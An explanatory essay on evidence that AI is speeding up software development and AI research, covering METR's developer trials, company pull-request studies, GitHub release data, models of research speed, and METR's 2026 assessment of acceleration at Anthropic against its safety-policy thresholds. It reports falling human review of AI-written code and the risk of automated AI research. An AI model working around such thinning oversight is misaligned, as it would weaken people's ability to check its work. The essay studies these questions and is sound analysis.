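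The example is pessimistic in one respect, because people can often repair a failed attempt. If repairs take two hours instead of eight and the one-hour check catches every failure, the average falls to two hours. Higher success rates also save time, but even an agent that never failed would save at most seven of the eight hours if someone still checked all its work. Removing the person requires either a program that can do the checking or a success rate so high that nobody needs to check.

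Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, agents will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. Despite this optimism about easily verified tasks, its author put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%.

The cost of running the agent also reduces the savings. If the person's time costs $100 an hour, saving three hours is worth $300. A run that cost $282, Claude Opus 5.5's average on TasteVal, would use up nearly all of that.

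### Measured effects on developers

METR directly measured how AI affected completion times in a trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Checking and repairing AI-written code may explain part of the slowdown, since METR (2025) found that an agent's code for some of the same tasks very rarely passed manual review.

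That result describes tools from the first half of 2025, and METR had trouble updating it. In the follow-up, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers from the original trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. If the developer submits only the eight, the measured saving is 5%, while the saving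 across all ten is 22%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Company records avoid the problem of recruiting people to work without AI, though they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output in June 2025. Output was measured as the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer. The company approached its target only in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with experience, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level under the strictest statistical controls. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull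 requests were also larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting up their work.

By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. If people had needed to do only a tenth of the work, output could have risen tenfold, but it rose by less than that. The share of work that AI does is therefore a poor guide to the speedup.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a collapse in quality. But developers can only reverse a faulty change if someone notices the fault, and people were reviewing changes less closely. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated reviews covered more changes than human reviews, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. He and colleagues also consider this company an unusually favorable case. It paid for AI tools without usage limits, and the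 gains barely appeared in its older code.

AI developers' public code shows some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations and found that human review generally became less common as signs of automation increased. Another person reviewed fewer than 30% of pull requests from contributors it calls "fleet operators", compared with about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. Part of that gap existed before the agents, because the fleet operators' review rate was only about 50% in early 2024.

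### From code to finished software

More code is useful only if the later stages of production can handle it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier and compared what each did next. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

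| Activity | Level after adopting AI tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The doubling that He and colleagues found was in the number of pull requests, so it is comparable to the 2.5 in this table. It doesn't measure how much more software that company delivered to customers.

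Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the need for people to review code and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all. At 0.25, if the two inputs start with equal weight and human effort stays fixed, doubling the AI's output raises the result by 21%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

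The number of new apps also rose in three of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch didn't rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, which includes most of the code that AI companies write for their own research.

### From code to research speed

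In July 2026, Kwa (2026) tried to calculate how much a rise in code output speeds up research. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5,

where the exponents reflect the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. With eight times the code and no change in the other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or 2.8.

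The estimate stays close to 2.8 for a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can substitute for other research work. It depends more on how much the extra code is worth. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early trial it seemed to use roughly 1.83 times as many, and adjusting for this reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and, in a more detailed model, the speedup to about two. Researchers may also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as elaborate dashboards. After weighing these doubts, Kwa settled on 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, and noted that others at METR disagreed.

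This calculation is in some tension with the findings on GitHub. If code and other research work were nearly as hard to substitute for each other as Demirer and colleagues estimate, an eightfold rise in code would require AI to have made coding over a hundred times faster, which Kwa finds implausible. Either researchers at an AI company can shift their time more easily than open-source developers can, or much of the added code has little value.

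Even a correct figure for researchers' output would not be the speed of research, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If compute stays the same, a 2.8-fold increase in labor makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes a 3.5-fold increase. A survey in which staff report being twice as productive is therefore not evidence that research has doubled in speed, even if the staff are right.

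Staff estimates of how much AI raises their productivity may be wrong. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers of this kind. This is partly because people mean different things by productivity. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how long the same tasks would have taken without it. If AI cuts the time to build a dashboard from two days to an hour, the gain in speed is large, but the gain in value is small if nobody needed the dashboard.

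### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve and then look for the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with access to the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

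METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The public part of its evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

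METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

To reach these conclusions, METR used several kinds of evidence that no task suite contains:

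- benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released
- records of training compute and staff numbers
- data on how staff used AI, including surveys and interviews
- internal estimates of algorithmic progress, analyses of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models

A task suite can show that an agent writes good code, but not whether the company then waits a week for processors to test it. Measuring how fast finished models improve already accounts for such delays. Records of compute and staffing help separate AI's contribution from that of larger budgets. Data on unreleased models matter because release dates can hide a change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump with the Mythos models and no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that reading hard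 to defend.

The assessment still has some of the limits of task suites, because its main measure of progress combines benchmark scores. Anthropic's models are close to the top of many of those benchmarks, and METR is unsure how well the scores reflect ability in ordinary work. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than a finding about well-specified tasks.

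The estimate also depends on the analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own data suggest, which would make the recent change smaller, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

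Outsiders can't check the most important parts of the argument. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic canceled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, and that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The public therefore has good evidence that an informed outside group believes AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect is.

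The size of the acceleration also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold that is met if progress reaches twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In April, the company described the acceleration as "well short" of such a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought the company had apparently already crossed it.

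### How much of the speedup comes from AI

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. Cotra reasons that better algorithms and more training compute both improve models. Since growth in training compute hasn't sped up, algorithmic progress must be 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. If labor and compute for experiments matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that keeping up the pace now takes about a tenfold increase. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

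The tenfold figure is four times Kwa's central estimate for the spring. The difference may be because Kwa counted only the effect of coding agents, or because AI's contribution was growing fast, with code per person rising from 2.5 to 8 times its old level in two quarters. AI may also have caused less of the acceleration than METR believes.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that much of the speedup came from growth in the compute used for research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also use compute to test ideas, and a company has a strong reason to give them more of it when they become more productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labor and research compute doubles the speed of research, while doubling labor alone raises it by only 46%. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the growth in research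 compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

This is partly a disagreement about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, without AI it would have had neither the extra compute nor the extra productivity, and METR's 80% could still be right. But the distinction matters for predicting future progress, because a company can copy an AI researcher much more easily than it can double its supply of processors.

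### Sooner automation or lasting acceleration

Davidson considers METR's report stronger evidence for the claim that AI will soon do all the work of AI research than for the claim that progress will then keep accelerating. The second claim depends on a loop in which better models supply more research labor, that labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

The evidence differs by stage. A moderate improvement in models recently produced a large increase in useful labor, which Davidson considers a reason to change his view substantially. The doubled pace also suggests that more labor can speed up research without an equal acceleration in compute, contrary to what some economists expected. Finally, some recent progress came from discoveries such as better reinforcement learning, so a given amount of effort may produce more improvement than Davidson had thought.

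Even if AI does all of the research labor, whether the loop speeds up depends on all of its stages together. Suppose a new model doubles research labor while compute stays fixed. By Greenblatt's formula, total effort then rises by 46%. If the next improvement of the same size needs 30% more effort than the last, it takes 89% as long (1.3/1.46), and progress accelerates. If it needs 60% more effort, it takes 109% as long, and progress slows down.

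The argument for bottlenecks is mainly about compute. Forethought, a research organization, says that a fixed supply of processors limits how many experiments can run at once, and that training each new generation of models can take months. More efficient algorithms could ease both constraints, so Forethought thinks a self-sustaining acceleration is still possible. Davidson adds that some algorithms may work only at larger scales, in which case researchers couldn't discover them without more compute, however many agents they had.

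METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. A bottleneck could also appear later, as labor becomes more plentiful relative to compute. If Tadepalli is right that research compute grew along with labor, the past year is weaker evidence of what labor can do alone than Davidson assumes.

Better records could narrow this disagreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. Regular figures on research compute would show whether progress keeps speeding up when labor grows faster than the supply of processors. Davidson expects fully automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if it doesn't keep speeding up.
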